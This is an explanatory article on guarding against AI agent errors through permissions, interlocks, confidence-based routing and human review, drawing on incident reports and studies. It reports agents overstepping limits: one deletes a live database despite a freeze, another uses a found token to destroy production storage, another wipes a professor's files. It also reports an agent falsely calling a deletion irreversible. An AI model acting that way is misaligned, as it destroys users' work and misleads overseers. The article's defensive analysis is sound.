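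Jarmak recommends giving agents read-only access by default. For a write, the agent should get permission for one named action on one target, and the permission should expire afterwards. Read access can be much broader, because agents that see only part of a system make worse decisions, but it carries the risk that an agent can disclose anything it can read. Jarmak also suggests testing that the ordinary account fails when it tries a forbidden write, and that the account with extra permission succeeds at the intended action but fails at similar destructive ones.

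A dry run becomes an interlock only if the agent can't skip it. The service should store the approved list of actions and carry out exactly that list. If the agent has to repeat the command instead, it may do something else, much as the settings at Tyler changed after the software had read them.

A spending cap limits the loss per day, so the total loss also depends on how long the error goes unnoticed. With the cap in the table, a mistake that takes three days to discover can cost $300,000. The service also has to deduct each payment from the allowance before sending it, or two agents can each spend the same remaining $10,000.

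The operating system or the service has to enforce permissions, because an agent can be wrong about where a boundary lies. *Claude Deleted Files Including a Professor's Law Notes* (Cross, 2026) describes an agent that deleted roughly 48,000 project files in 103 seconds, although its instructions were to change only a test copy. A link between folders had led it from the copy into the real project. The deletion would have failed if the agent's user account had lacked permission to delete those files.

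Cross's main story shows the value of a backup the agent can't reach. On November 4, 2026, the law professor William Baude asked Claude to renumber some pages, and Claude deleted a syllabus and a year of lecture notes. Baude recovered the files because Dropbox had kept earlier versions that Claude couldn't touch.

### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, Replit's agent deleted the live database of an app it was building with Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. Lemkin had been working on the app for nine days and had ordered a freeze on changes. According to Fortune (2025), the database held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. SaaStr reports that the agent had kept changing code despite eleven warnings in capital letters. The development and live versions of the app shared one database, and the agent had direct access to it.

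Keeping the live database separate and giving the agent no credentials for it would have prevented the deletion, whether or not the agent respected the freeze. Heise online's *Artificial intelligence* reported that Replit adopted this remedy within days. Published apps now get their own production database, but publishing an app still applies structural changes from the development database to the live one. If an agent removes a column during development, publishing may remove it from the live data too, so someone should read the list of changes first.

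The agent also told Lemkin that the deletion was irreversible. The Stack found that Replit's documentation already described a rollback that covered database changes, and Replit recovered the data, according to Universidad de Alicante's *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*. After an accident, people should check for backups themselves instead of relying on what the agent tells them.

Something similar happened to PocketOS, which makes software for car-rental companies. A coding agent was working on a problem in a test environment when it found an access token on the user's machine. It used the token to delete a storage volume at the hosting company Railway that held the live database. AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the incident to April 24, 2026, and identifies the agent as Cursor, reportedly running Claude Opus 4.6.

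The Daily WTF quotes the founder of PocketOS, who had created the token to add and remove web domains and didn't know it could also delete volumes. Abdelwahab gives Railway's side in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The token had access to the whole account, although Railway also offered tokens limited to a single project or environment. Users had 48 hours to undo a deletion made in Railway's dashboard, but a deletion through the programming interface (API) took effect at once and made the backups appear to be gone too. Railway later recovered the data, and it keeps disaster backups at another site.

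A token limited to the test environment would have stopped the agent, but PocketOS wanted this token for managing domains, presumably those of its live service. A token limited to the live environment might still have been able to delete the live volume. The company needed a token limited to one type of action, such as editing domains, as well as to one environment.

Railway's own fix is more robust because it doesn't depend on customers choosing the right token. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) explains that deletions through the API can now be undone for 48 hours, as deletions through the dashboard already could. Railway could have made this change earlier. Another customer had lost a volume on April 13, and a Railway employee replied that the 48-hour window applied only to the dashboard (*Postgress volume lost*, 2026).

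### What interlocks cost

Brian Strom and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested a strong interlock in a randomized trial from 2006 to 2007. It was designed to stop doctors from prescribing warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with a common antibiotic, because the combination can cause dangerous bleeding. About 2,000 clinicians got either the usual intervention by a pharmacist or what Penn Medicine calls a "nearly hard stop", which blocked the order unless the clinician certified, by a deliberately inconvenient method, that the patient needed both drugs.

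Clinicians dropped the order after 57.2% of alerts in the group with the block, compared with 13.5% in the other group. The group with the block had 194 alerts, so the block stopped about 85 more orders than the usual practice would have. But it delayed treatment for four patients who needed one of the drugs promptly, and the university's ethics board ended the trial after about six months. The board had at first rejected the study because the block seemed so obviously effective that withholding it from anyone would be unethical.

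Accounts differ on how serious the delays were. Penn Medicine says none of the four patients came to harm, but in Fierce Healthcare's *How hard or soft should a computerized physician order entry alert be?* Strom says introducing the block "actually hurt people". The trial measured prescriptions, not bleeding, so it can't show whether the block did more good than harm. It does show that withholding an action isn't always a safe fallback. Some actions, such as paying a supplier, can usually wait a day, but a patient may need an antibiotic sooner.

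Softer warnings have the opposite problem of being easy to ignore. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a later systematic review, reports that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts aren't clinically relevant, so ignoring them is often reasonable, but the habit may carry over to the ones that matter. Therac-25 operators had learned the same habit. At one clinic, staff saw an average of 40 dose-rate malfunctions on some days, and they could resume treatment after most stops by pressing one key.

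People also find ways around interlocks that slow them down. Many hospitals keep medicines in locked cabinets that normally release a drug only after a pharmacist has verified the prescription. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that frequent use of the emergency override for non-urgent cases was a common concern. Queues at the cabinet made nurses more likely to use the override.

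The invoice company will face milder versions of these problems. If 2% of its 2,000 monthly invoices come from suppliers that have really changed banks, staff have to make 40 telephone calls a month. At 15 minutes each, the calls take ten hours, which is worthwhile if one of them prevents a $20,000 loss. But if the calls pile up and suppliers start complaining, someone will be tempted to approve new accounts in bulk. The review of drug cabinets mentions a useful countermeasure, requiring a reason for each override. Administrators can then see which reasons keep coming up and fix the cause, for example by asking suppliers to report a change of bank before they send the next invoice.

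## Choosing which cases a person reviews

Ordinary code already sends some invoices to a person, such as those with changed bank details or an unreadable total. The others pass every check, but a few are still wrong. Reading all 2,000 invoices a month at four minutes each would take about 133 hours, so the company wants to find the ones most worth reading.

The standard approach is selective prediction, in which the system gives each answer a confidence score, accepts the answers that score above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The share it accepts is called its coverage. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, trace the idea to a 1957 paper. With a language model, the score can be a confidence the model states in words, the probability it assigned to the words it wrote, or the share of repeated runs that give the same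 answer.

### Coverage and errors

Raising the threshold lowers coverage and, if the score is informative, also lowers the error rate among the accepted answers. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) measured this on 1,218 test prompts. The last column below adds a calculation for the whole workflow. It assumes reviewers correct 70% of the errors they receive and never change a right answer to a wrong one.

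| Coverage | Accepted answers | Errors among them | Error rate among them | Residual error after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,218 | 89 | 7.3% | 7.3% |
| 80% | 975 | 25 | 2.6% | 3.6% |
| 35% | 427 | 0 | 0% | 2.2% |
| 0% | 0 | – | – | 2.2% |

The least confident fifth of the answers contained 64 of the 89 errors, while a random fifth would have contained about 18. Reviewing the least confident fifth halves the residual error.

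The error rate among accepted answers can look better than the workflow really is. At 80% coverage it is 2.6%, but reviewers also miss about 19 of the 64 errors they receive, which brings the residual error to 3.6%. Going from 35% coverage to none gives the reviewers about 54% more answers to read (1,218 instead of 791) and changes nothing, because the most confident answers held no errors to find. At that point only better reviewers can lower the residual error. (By the rule of three, a clean run of 427 answers is still compatible with an error rate of 0.7%.)

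Rabanser and Papernot compare such results with a perfect ranking, in which every right answer scores higher than every wrong one. This model was right 92.7% of the time, so a perfect ranking would have let it accept 92.7% of its answers without error. They trace the shortfall to five causes: cases where the input doesn't determine the right answer, weaknesses of the model, errors in the ranking, chance in small samples, and a remainder that includes changes in the data.

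### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so answers scored at 80% are right 80% of the time. It discriminates well if wrong answers get lower scores than right ones.

Suppose a model reports 97% confidence on every invoice and gets 97% of them right. It is perfectly calibrated, but every invoice has the same score, so the score can't be used to pick out the 3% that are wrong. Another model reports 99.9% on every invoice it gets right and 99% on every invoice it gets wrong. It is badly calibrated, since its 99% answers are never right, but sending a person every invoice that scores below 99.5% would catch all the errors and include no correct invoices.

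Routing therefore depends on discrimination, which is often measured by the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Rabanser and Papernot show that recalibrating a model's confidence scores rarely improves routing, though many teams try it. For example, shrinking all of the overconfident scores with one formula changes the numbers but leaves the answers in the same order, so a system that accepts a given share of answers still accepts the same ones. In their tests on images and text, only methods that added information about each case improved the order much.

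Recalibration can help if it adjusts scores differently for different kinds of case. If the model is overconfident only on handwritten invoices, lowering just those scores moves those invoices down the ranking. Calibration also matters when the company wants to compare a score with a cost, because the score must then be a real probability.

### When a review pays for itself

Let p be the probability that an answer is wrong, C the cost of an error that gets through, d the reviewer's catch rate and R the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected cost is pC. With one, the company pays R and still suffers the errors the reviewer misses, so the expected cost is R + p(1 − d)C. The review is worth doing when

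p × d × C > R, or p > R/(dC).

Suppose an invoice with a wrong total costs $200 to sort out. A review takes four minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, or $2, and catches 70% of errors. The company should then review any invoice whose chance of being wrong is above 2/(0.7 × 200), or about 1.4%.

At 97% accuracy, the average invoice has a 3% chance of being wrong, well above the threshold. If the confidence score were useless, the company should review every invoice. With a good score, the company can save money by identifying invoices that are safe enough to skip.

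*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same rule for a reviewer who is always right. The threshold here would then be 1% instead of 1.4%, so fewer cases are worth reviewing when the reviewer is less reliable. If the reviewer also spoils a right answer with probability s, the threshold becomes (R/C + s)/(d + s). Spoiling one right answer in 200 raises it from 1.4% to 2.1%.

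Costs and catch rates vary by kind of error. For a $20 ledger error, the same review is worth its cost only if the chance of error is above 14%. Rereading a skillfully forged invoice may catch almost nothing, even when forgery is likely, and calling the supplier would be a better use of the time. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026) argues for this reason that cases should be ranked by what a review would achieve, not just by how likely they are to be wrong. In its test, the two rankings nearly tied on one measure, and ranking by review value did better on another. That advantage depends on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers can fix.

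The cost rule minimizes average cost, but it doesn't ensure that the workflow meets an error limit or that the company has enough reviewers. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) proposes choosing the threshold on one set of documents and testing it on another. If no threshold meets the error limit with the reviewers available, the company shouldn't automate the task, and it mustn't loosen the threshold after seeing the test errors.

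### Letting the model decide when to ask

A simpler design is to tell the model to ask for help when it is unsure. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan or whether a hotel guest would cancel. For each case, they told the model how accurate a simple prediction rule was on similar cases, then asked it to choose between acting and handing over to a person.

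The models differed widely in how readily they handed cases over. GPT-5-mini mostly acted once the stated accuracy passed about 53%, while GPT-5-nano, from the same family, did so only above 91%. Two of the models handed over more than half of their cases whatever the stated accuracy. Without a stated accuracy, most models behaved as if they were more accurate than they were.

The researchers then told GPT-5-mini that a wrong answer was four times as bad as asking. At that ratio, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. Its share of correct choices between answering and asking rose from 65% to 76%, and to 87% when it also reasoned for longer. A small model trained to multiply the error rate by the ratio, and compare the result with 1, chose correctly practically 100% of the time.

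But one line of ordinary code can do that calculation. When the researchers withheld the accuracy figure, the trained model made one up and its score fell to about 84%. Estimating the probability of error is the difficult part, so a company should work on that and use code to apply the threshold. These models are fairly small, and the strongest current ones may choose better, but they would still be doing arithmetic that code can do with almost no compute.

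### A threshold with a guarantee

A threshold that worked on a few hundred test cases may have been lucky. Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic (2025), in *Probably Approximately Correct Labels*, give a method that limits this risk. The user chooses a tolerance, such as 0.5% of cases wrong, and a permitted chance of failure, such as 5%. The method then works on a fixed batch of cases:

1. The model answers every case in the batch and gives each answer an uncertainty score.
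2. Experts answer a random sample of the cases.
3. For each possible threshold, code uses the sample to calculate an upper bound on the share of the batch that is both wrong and below the threshold.
4. Code finds the lowest threshold at which this bound exceeds the tolerance. The system accepts the model's answers below it, and experts answer the rest.

Suppose the company wants to digitize an archive of 100,000 old invoices with at most 0.5% wrong. Experts read 600 at random and find that the model got 18 wrong. The lowest uncertainty score among those 18 is 0.2, so the model got every sampled invoice below 0.2 right. By the rule of three, the company can be 95% confident that at most 0.5% of the archive is both wrong and below 0.2. It accepts everything below 0.2 and sends the rest to the experts.

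The threshold can safely be picked after looking at the sample, even though trying thousands of thresholds gives thousands of chances to be wrong. Raising the threshold can only let in more errors, so there is one critical threshold at which the true share of errors first exceeds the tolerance. The method fails only if its bound is wrong at that threshold, which has at most a 5% chance of happening.

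The guarantee holds even if the uncertainty scores are worthless, but then the experts have to do nearly all the work. Candès and colleagues tested the method with a 5% tolerance, using GPT-4o on the text tasks and an older image model on ImageNet, a large set of labeled photographs. They compared it with a fixed rule that sends an item to an expert whenever the uncertainty is 10% or more.

| Task | Error rate of the AI alone | Expert labels saved | Error rate with the guarantee | Error rate with the fixed rule |
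|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias of articles | 37.7% | 14% | 4.1% | 3.0% |
| Headlines' stance on global warming | 24.8% | 28% | 4.6% | 10.1% |
| Misinformation | 18.6% | 18% | 3.8% | 7.1% |
| ImageNet | 21.7% | 60% | 4.7% | 3.2% |

The fixed rule missed the 5% target on two of the four tasks. The savings also depend on how well the cases are ranked. GPT-4o was more accurate on misinformation than on global warming, but it saved the experts less work on misinformation, presumably because its uncertainty was a poorer guide to its errors on that task.

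Better ranking can save much more expert labeling. On political bias, GPT-4o alone saved 14% of the expert labels and Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone saved 8%. A small trained router that chose between the two models for each article and re-estimated the uncertainty saved 42%.

The guarantee assumes the experts' answers are correct, so it doesn't cover errors the experts make. It limits only the average error rate over the batch, so all the permitted errors could fall on one supplier. A very strict limit also requires many expert answers. By the same arithmetic as before, a limit of one error in 100,000 would need about 300,000 of them.

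Most importantly, the guarantee covers only the batch that supplied the sample. A fresh sample of 600 is 0.6% of an archive of 100,000 invoices but 30% of the company's 2,000 monthly invoices, so the company will be tempted to set a threshold once and keep it.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) uses past cases to set a threshold for accepting answers that limits the error rate among those accepted in future. Its guarantee, like the one in *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025), requires past and future cases to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. A new scanner, a supplier with an odd layout or an updated model breaks this assumption, and the formula doesn't detect the change.

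### Injury reports

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) uses a model's confidence to decide which cases go to people. Each year it collects roughly 300,000 short descriptions of workplace injuries and gives each up to six codes. For example, a sanitation worker who slips on a wet gym floor and breaks an arm gets codes for janitor, fracture, arm, fall and floor. People assigned all the codes until 2014. Since then, a model has assigned a code when its confidence exceeds a threshold, and people have coded the rest, according to BLS's *Automated Coding of Injury and Illness Data*.

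In *Autocoding the Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, Measure describes how BLS looked for the threshold. A panel of experts recoded 1,000 cases to create an answer key. For each possible threshold, Measure combined the model's codes for cases above it with the human codes for cases below it, and compared the result with the key. This counts the mistakes people make on the cases they receive as well as the model's. BLS also holds back a sample of cases to keep reassessing the model, which is the only way to find the mistakes it makes with high confidence.

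These shares of codes that the model assigned come from BLS's *Percent of SOII codes automatically assigned by survey year*:

| Survey year | Occupation | Nature of injury | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 26% | 0% | 0% |
| 2016 | 75% | 70% | 14% |
| 2019 | 90% | 94% | 73% |
| 2020 | 65% | 73% | 66% |
| 2022 | 83% | 95% | 93% |
| 2023 | 89% | 72% | 81% |

The share of codes that the model assigned fell in 2020, when BLS used a keyword rule in ordinary code to send every case that mentioned "covid" or "corona" to a person. The rule overrode the model's confidence score because the model hadn't been trained on such cases and might have been highly confident in wrong codes. In 2023, BLS adopted a new classification of injuries, and the model's share of injury codes fell. Its share of occupation codes, which the new classification didn't affect, rose.

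Measure (2017), in *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding*, estimated that a new version of the model made 39% fewer errors than the manual process, which included several rounds of review. Some of the remaining errors have no clear remedy. For example, a "firefighter/paramedic" fits two occupation codes, and pairs of expert coders agreed only 70.4% of the time.

High coverage doesn't prove high accuracy, and BLS's coverage figures don't include the current error rate. Still, a wrong code here slightly distorts a statistic, which is much less serious than a wrong payment.

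### Illegible addresses

When US postal machines can't read an address, they send a picture of it to a person, who types in what the machines need. In the late 1990s the Postal Service had 55 centers for this work, and its machines could read fewer than half of addresses. Now they can read about 99%, and one center remains, in Salt Lake City. The center's staff of more than 730 receive about 2.3 million images a day, according to USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone* (2024). NALC, the letter carriers' union, put the figure at 4.7 million in 2021.

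According to an older USPS employee profile, each worker handled about 900 images an hour, at around 3.5 seconds each. At that speed, 2.3 million images a day take about 2,600 hours of work, so reviewing even 1% of a very large volume occupies hundreds of people.

The 99% figure counts the addresses the machine could read, whether or not it read them correctly. Still, the arrangement has lasted 30 years. It works because the machine can usually distinguish an illegible scrawl from a clear address, and people are good at reading scrawls. The decline in handwritten letters also helped.

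### Mammograms

The best evidence on outcomes comes from MASAI, a breast cancer screening trial in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. The trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to this standard procedure or to screening in which an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9 and two read those scored 10, as AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* describes.

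About 90% of the examinations went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*. That means about 1.1 readings per woman instead of two, which fits the 44% drop in reading work that the trial measured.

The final results cover interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a normal screening and before the next one. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided in advance to accept a rate up to 20% higher with AI. The AI procedure passed narrowly, because the upper end of the confidence interval was 18% higher. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

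The solid finding in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* is that radiologists did much less reading without missing noticeably more cancers. The paper also presents the 82 interval cancers in the AI-supported group, compared with 93 in the other group, as a reduction, but a difference that small could easily be chance. The higher detection rate can't be attributed to routing alone, because the AI also marked suspicious areas on the images. A radiologist still read every mammogram, so the trial doesn't show that an AI could clear women by itself.

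### An experiment in which routing didn't help

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, had much less success. They collected 35,613 judgments from 416 paid online raters on 3,957 questions, such as whether a chatbot was lying or whether an agent's plan was dangerous. Anthropic's Sonnet answered 65.3% correctly, while groups of three raters who voted on the answer got 62.5% right.

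The raters and Sonnet made different mistakes. The raters were right and Sonnet wrong on 12.7% of questions, so a perfect router, which would pick the right answer whenever either gave one, would have scored 78.0%. People also complemented a model better than another model did. The correlation between human and model errors was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between Sonnet and Google's Gemini.

The real routers captured almost none of this. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence signal, calibration method and pairing of people with models, and compared each with the people or the model alone, whichever was better. Even when they picked the best routing rule for each combination after seeing the test results, which favors the routers, the routers averaged 0.3 percentage points below the better of the two.

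Part of the reason is that the models' stated confidence only weakly distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.73 for Sonnet and 0.68 for Gemini. Recalibrating made the pooled figures more accurate but didn't make them reliably separate right answers from wrong ones.

The raters were also weak reviewers. They were right on only 36.7% of the questions Sonnet got wrong, and wrong on about 24% of those it got right. With these rates, the rule above implies that, even if reviews cost nothing, passing a question to the raters helps only when Sonnet has more than a 39% chance of being wrong. Some groups of questions should have met this condition, so the poor result suggests that the questions that were hard for Sonnet were often hard for the raters too. Showing raters the model's suggested answers lowered the share of Sonnet's errors they corrected from 36.7% to 20.6%.

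### Why the deployments did better

Much of the difference comes from the choice of tasks. Shi and colleagues wanted room for improvement, so they kept only tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%. They dropped a test of finding hidden backdoors in code, for example, because the model scored 95.8%. The cutoff suited their purpose, but it excluded the kind of work where a system can safely accept most cases. In postal sorting, code can handle 99% of addresses because most are easy.

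The deployments also had more modest goals. The Swedish researchers wanted to show that less reading did no serious harm, and BLS wanted good codes with less manual work. Shi and colleagues tested whether people and the model together could beat either alone. Sonnet was slightly more accurate than the raters on the study's questions, so someone who only wanted to save labor could have used it alone.

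The reviewers' expertise on the difficult cases also matters. A radiologist has years of training in reading mammograms, while the online raters had little knowledge of deceptive chatbots. BLS's model beat its coders on average, but coders can still do better on the cases where the model is unsure. Measure's comparison of thresholds was a way to find out where they did.

Finally, BLS's model had one narrow task and more than a million coded examples to learn from. Shi and colleagues fitted each routing rule to questions from several datasets at once, then applied it to other questions, including some from two datasets not used in the fitting. A score that separates easy from hard questions overall may fail to separate them within any one type of question.

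Reading totals from invoices resembles the postal work, so routing should work well for it. Judging whether an unusual invoice is fraudulent is closer to the questions in the experiment. The company can test each task separately by giving its reviewers a few hundred of the model's least confident cases, without the model's answers, and checking both sets of answers against the original documents or by calling the supplier. If the reviewers would spoil about as many correct answers as they fix, sending them more cases will add work without reducing errors.

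## Making human review catch errors

The calculations above assumed that reviewers catch 70% of the errors in the work they check. If a model gets 3% of invoices wrong, and clerks read every invoice without introducing new errors, that rate leaves 0.9% of invoices wrong. A catch rate of 40% leaves 1.8% wrong, though the clerks still spend four minutes on each invoice. In several of the experiments below, people caught at most 40% of errors.

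In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job turns the worker into a supervisor and takes away the experience a supervisor needs when the machine fails. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) traces today's concern about people overseeing AI agents back to that paper.

### Following wrong advice

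Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it closely enough to catch its errors. Aviation researchers described it first, according to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on medical reasoning. In the review's clearest example, an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggested ratings they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

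| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The last column shows the share of errors caught. Even the very experienced radiologists missed more than half of them. The same effect was milder among Shi and colleagues' online raters, who corrected little more than half as many of the model's errors after seeing its answers as they did without seeing them.

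Training people about AI doesn't seem to be enough. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomized trial from the summer of 2025 with 44 physicians in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

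The physicians with error-free advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those with the flawed advice. Their scores for reasoning were 84.9% and 73.3%, respectively.

These averages understate the effect of a wrong recommendation, because half of the advice in the flawed group was correct. If the correct advice helped both groups equally, the whole gap of about 14 points comes from the three cases with wrong advice, where the gap must have been about 29 points. The averages also include participants who didn't look at the advice. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted ChatGPT.

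The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so some of the gap may come from good advice helping one group rather than bad advice misleading the other. Either way, a company can't assume a training course will protect it from plausible errors.

### When the AI gets worse

An obvious remedy is to have reviewers form their own view before they see the model's answer. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 48 physicians, 18 of whom were still in their final year of medical school. All 48 classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half of them saw the AI's suggestion first. The others answered first, then saw the suggestion and could change their answer.

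The researchers told everyone that the AI had scored 96% in earlier tests, but they had edited its suggestions so that it was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong.

The physicians' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block of ten to 58% in the last. Every AI suggestion in the last block was wrong, so they caught 58% of the errors, when tossing a coin would have caught 50%. Physicians who formed a view before seeing the AI's suggestion averaged 52% in the last block, compared with 65% for those who saw the suggestion first. With only 24 people in each group, that difference could be chance, but it is no evidence that forming a view first helps.

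The physicians' initial answers, given before they saw the AI's suggestion, stayed about equally accurate throughout, but they lost accuracy when they revised those answers. Their confidence in their own judgment fell faster than their trust in the AI, perhaps because they believed the 96% figure and concluded that they were the problem. Afterward, only six of the 48 mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 did.

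Reviewers didn't help much when the AI was working well, either. In the first block the AI was right 90% of the time, so the physicians would have done better by accepting everything. Schlicker and colleagues suggest two standards for successful oversight. One is that the person and the AI together do better than the AI alone, and the other is that they do no worse than the person alone. The physicians missed the first standard in the first block and the second in the other three.

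The setting is artificial. Few real systems go from 90% to 0% within 40 cases, and a physician would normally know more about the patient than one recording reveals. But physicians at work are busier, and real malfunctions are often harder to notice than this one.

The result suggests keeping the reviewer's first answer instead of inviting them to revise it. A clerk could type an invoice's total from the page without seeing the model's reading, and code could compare the two. If they differ, a second clerk checks the page. This arrangement removes the step at which the physicians went wrong, though the experiment didn't test it. Typing takes longer than approving the model's number, so the company might do this only for fields where a mistake is expensive.

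### Rare errors

People also miss errors just because errors are rare, even with no machine to mislead them. In 2005, Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets. People missed 7% of the targets when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

People seem to adjust separately to how often each kind of target appears. In a baggage-screening game with 78 illegal items, players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

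This is a problem for the invoice company because its most expensive error is also its rarest. A clerk who corrects misread totals every day may overlook the one invoice a year that lists a stranger's bank account, which is another reason to rely on an interlock for that error.

Researchers have had trouble getting people to miss fewer rare targets. Wolfe and colleagues later tried seven changes to the task, such as forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that people detected more rare targets with only one of the changes, which was to insert short bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right. That change also produced more false alarms.

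Fleck and Mitroff (2007) are more optimistic. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, they found that many misses are hasty responses that people correct if given the chance. Someone who has pressed "nothing here" 50 times in a row may press it again just before noticing the target. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* accepts this explanation only in some circumstances, but an undo button takes so little work to add that the company should have one anyway. Clerks will have time to use it if payments wait until 5 p.m.

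Sending reviewers only the least confident answers should help too. In the test of 1,218 prompts in the previous section, someone who read only the least confident fifth would find an error in about one answer in four, instead of one in 14. Adding confident answers to the queue as a precaution makes errors rarer again, and could lead reviewers to miss more of the errors in the doubtful ones. The test didn't use human reviewers, so the size of this effect is unknown.

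### Work that looks finished

A language model's mistakes are particularly easy to overlook because they usually appear in complete, well-presented work. Dissanayake and colleagues studied this with 36 people who knew at least basic Python. (This is the study of overconfident reviewers that Wang and colleagues cite.) Each participant had a coding agent write six short functions. Two of the functions were correct. Two had a blatant defect, which made the automated checks fail with a comment that pointed to the problem. The other two had a silent defect, so they passed the checks but broke one of the written requirements.

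Participants readily noticed the blatant defects. They fixed only 28 of the 71 silent ones (39%), although the instructions warned that the checks covered just the basics. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Most of them did try to check. Dissanayake and colleagues followed each case to the point at which the reviewing broke down:

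| What the participant did | Cases out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did something beyond running the required checks | 65 |
| Examined a risk specific to this task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

(Participants fixed two more defects without going through all of these stages.)

The biggest loss comes between the first two rows. In 23 cases, people did something generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own code. In one task, the agent had to add up a member's charges and subtract refunds, but its code ignored the refunds. Neither the supplied example nor a test with a canceled charge would necessarily expose this. A test with one charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should be zero.

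Telling reviewers to be more careful is therefore unlikely to help much, because they need to know which specific thing could be wrong. Beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced ones 57%, but experience with AI agents made no difference.

Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so a minimum reviewing time wouldn't necessarily help. How thoroughly participants said they had checked was a better guide to whether they had fixed the defect than how confident they felt. Those who fixed one silent defect and missed the other rated their thoroughness almost a point higher out of five, on average, for the one they fixed.

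People may catch more errors after learning about their past mistakes. After three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had done, and their success with silent defects rose from 28% to 51%. More of their checks went to the right place, though they didn't check more often. Practice could explain part of the improvement.

A visible failure also seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a blatant one, but only one of 11 when a single correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so this is weak evidence. The 39% figure shouldn't be generalized too far either, because the share of silent defects that participants fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another.

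### Second checks

If one reviewer misses too many errors, the company could add another. Suppose each catches 70% of errors. If they work independently, together they miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If the second just confirms whatever the first decided, the company pays for two reviewers and still misses 30%.

Many hospitals require two nurses to check high-risk medicines. In an independent check, the second nurse works out the dose from the prescription without knowing the first nurse's result. In a primed check, the first nurse shows the second the result and asks whether it looks right. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook et al., 2021) reports observations of nurses on children's wards. Nearly all of the required double checks were primed, and errors did not differ significantly between these and single checks.

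A clerk who sees the model's total beside the invoice is also doing a primed check, with the model in place of the first nurse. Adding a second clerk who sees both the model's total and the first clerk's approval makes the priming worse, because the second clerk then has two earlier results to agree with.

Even independent reviewers won't reach the 9% if the same errors are hard for both. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies of rare targets have found mixed results on whether a second searcher helps, and that paying two people for every case may be too expensive. The company can limit the expense by routing only the few invoices where a mistake would be very costly to a second reader.

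### Paying for attention

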